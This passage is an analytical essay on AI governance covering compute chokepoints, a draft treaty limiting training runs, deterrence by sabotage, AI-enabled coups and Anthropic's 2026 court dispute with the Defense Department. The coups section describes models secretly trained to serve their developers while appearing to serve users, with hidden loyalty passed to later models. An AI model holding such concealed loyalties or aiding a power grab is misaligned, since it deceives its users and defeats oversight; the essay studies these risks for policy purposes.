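Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. These chips are expensive, and few companies can make them. They also can't build copies of themselves, which a nanofactory could do. In these respects, AI chips are more like enriched uranium than the common feedstock of molecular manufacturing.

Scher and colleagues measure computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity, and intelligence agencies could probably find ones with about 10,000. The researchers are unsure whether agencies could find data centres with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

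On the MIRI team's assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 12,000 of them for 100 days. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, had used fewer operations than that. Some of the world's best models may therefore come from training runs close to the smallest that a foreign intelligence agency could find without help from inside the country.

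Better algorithms weaken the chokepoint further. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen H100s could finish it in about a week. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate of about sixfold a year, which would shorten the four years to two and a half.

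When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can download the model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor conversations. Nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months that October. If these gaps persist, a safeguard that exists only on a company's own servers delays a determined attacker by months.

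Running such a model still takes hardware, but not always enough to attract attention. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on sixteen H100s. Chip monitoring would therefore do little to stop people from running dangerous models they have already downloaded. It could still prevent worse ones, because whoever publishes a model has to train it first.

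### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The MIRI team has drafted a treaty that relies on this chokepoint. The United States and China would lead a coalition and hold the first two seats on its Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site or declare the site where it stands. The rules for training depend on the number of operations:

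| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and it may use only approved methods | 7 days to 2 years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | More than 2 years |

The upper limit is a hundredth of Kaplan's 10²⁶. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not make large changes to them.

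The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would soon make the limits useless. Governments would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. If a member suspected a secret project, it could request an inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours.

Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, including those of states that never joined. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

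Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse some of these powers, particularly the power to track researchers. They reply that the current course is more dangerous to liberty, because a company could build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave a handful of people permanently in control. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

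This reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon. To anyone who doubts that, the draft imposes definite restrictions to prevent a speculative tyranny, much as early surveillance for nanoweapons would. The limits on research are the most troubling for civil liberties, because they forbid teaching and publishing as well as building. The draft's precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this rule violates freedom of speech.

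The Executive Council is also a weak point because it can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their intelligence agencies to check each other. But the technical body would have to share everything it collected with both governments, one of which already uses AI to suppress protest.

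The treaty might also come too late for inspection to work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that it may be very difficult to build verification methods that can withstand highly capable AI adversaries.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is sceptical of moratoriums, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless". It expects what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by secretly corrupting its training runs and perhaps eventually by attacking its data centres. The fear of sabotage would discourage states from trying. For this to work, governments would have to spy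 on each other's AI projects. The strategy also favours openness about data centres so that rivals don't misjudge them.

To guard against terrorists, the strategy recommends controls like those on uranium. Governments would monitor chip shipments and inventories, and chips could report their own location. Companies would protect their model weights from theft. They would also screen users for malicious requests, as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens, and this screening is the only control ordinary people would notice.

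Opponents of export controls argue that controlling chips would concentrate power and could lead to a world government. They would sell chips to anyone and publish models freely because they think AI mostly favours defenders. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that this would also arm terrorists, and that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. They present their plan as multipolar, with several states remaining strong enough to stop any one of them from taking over.

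Mutual sabotage might stop one country from dominating the rest and imposing a world government, but it would not stop a government from using AI against its own citizens, since its rivals would have little reason to intervene. The three writers themselves warn that AI surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent if a state mistook an ordinary data centre for a bid for supremacy.

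Both proposals, however, are more restrained than universal surveillance, because they would put much more effort into watching companies and governments than into watching the public.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy. Like Drexler in 1986, they start from a ruler's need for other people. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, the plotters would need far fewer willing helpers.

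On this argument, a small group could use AI to stage a coup in three ways. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems designed to obey one person. Developers could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users, and that hidden loyalty might pass to later models it helped to build. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The argument is a forecast, since no one has staged such a coup. It also assumes AI systems will be reliable enough to replace a large organisation.

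If the argument is right, who monitors AI matters a great deal. An agency with sole access to inspect every advanced model might learn which one would be most useful in a coup, and might be able to copy it. An agency that used AI for monitoring would have fewer employees who could refuse an improper order or tell a journalist about it. The MIRI draft allows for chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely if it could not confirm compliance. Anyone who took control of this shutoff system could disable a rival's AI and keep their own running.

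A company would also be a risky choice, because one that built the strongest models and screened everyone's conversations would know what its critics, competitors and regulators were asking.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions. Applying this to monitoring would mean dividing the work among separate institutions. One body could track chips without being able to switch them off, a second could test models without being able to copy them, and courts could decide when either body may identify a person. The MIRI draft does some of this, because governments would not gain access to models they had not trained unless the owner agreed.

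Dividing power slows decisions, which could be dangerous in an emergency. But training an AI model takes weeks or months, so a court would usually have longer to consider a suspicious data centre than a nanofactory that could finish a weapon overnight.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company can limit how a government uses its technology for surveillance. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already used Anthropic's Claude widely for tasks such as intelligence analysis and planning. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

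In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Amodei refused on 26 February. He said the department had threatened both to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the restrictions. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

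Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He objected that some domestic mass surveillance is legal only because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI, and gave purchased data as his example. According to the German broadcaster DW, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on social media that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the armed forces had "no interest" in using AI for it.

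These positions are partly compatible. If all mass surveillance of Americans were illegal, Anthropic's restriction would not have stopped the department from doing anything lawful. The restriction mattered if, as Amodei argued, a government could lawfully buy scattered records and use AI to combine them. Neither man's statement shows that the department planned to do so.

The other disagreement was over who should decide. The department did not want a supplier's rules to limit a military operation. Anthropic later said that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad categories of use.

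On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results:

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she considered the designation unlawful retaliation. The department could still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains.
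- On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

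The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

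Whatever the courts decide, a supplier's contract is weak protection against mass surveillance, because the government can buy from a company that sets fewer conditions or run a downloadable model that has no supplier to object. The case also complicates Davidson's proposal to train AI systems to refuse certain orders. Such restrictions could partly replace officials who refuse to cooperate, but the appeals court accepted them as evidence that a product was unreliable.

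The department has a reasonable point about accountability, since voters can't remove the head of a company. A law would address both concerns better than a contract. If Congress required a warrant before agencies could buy or combine data about Americans, the rule would bind every agency and supplier, and elected representatives would have written it.

### Where the comparison fails

The argument is stronger for AI in some ways and weaker in others because AI already exists. Companies can test a system for detecting dangerous requests on real users and real attempts at misuse, whereas nobody has ever observed someone building a nanoweapon. Regulators can also correct a badly chosen threshold after seeing how models perform. But restrictions on AI would take away something people already use, while a ban on home nanofactories would deprive them only of future benefits.

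AI depends on chips, a physical bottleneck that molecular manufacturing might lack. But model weights are as easy to copy as a weapon design. Controls on chips therefore work best before somebody trains a dangerous model, just as controls on nanofactories would work best before somebody defeats the security on one.

AI could also cause harm that nobody intended. If a company lost control of a system it had built in good faith, monitoring citizens for malicious intent would not have revealed the problem. An inspector at the data centre would have had a better chance of noticing it.

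The largest difference is how much of people's lives the monitoring would expose. An inspector who counts chips learns nothing about what anyone does at home, so a person could support the MIRI draft's inspections and still reject Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. This difference will last only as long as dangerous training needs large data centres. If ordinary computers became sufficient, governments would have to choose between accepting the risk and watching people's homes, as they would with home nanofactories. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable in any case, so they would restrict research instead. Molecular manufacturing could also force this choice if, as Drexler expected, nanofactories made powerful computers very cheaply.
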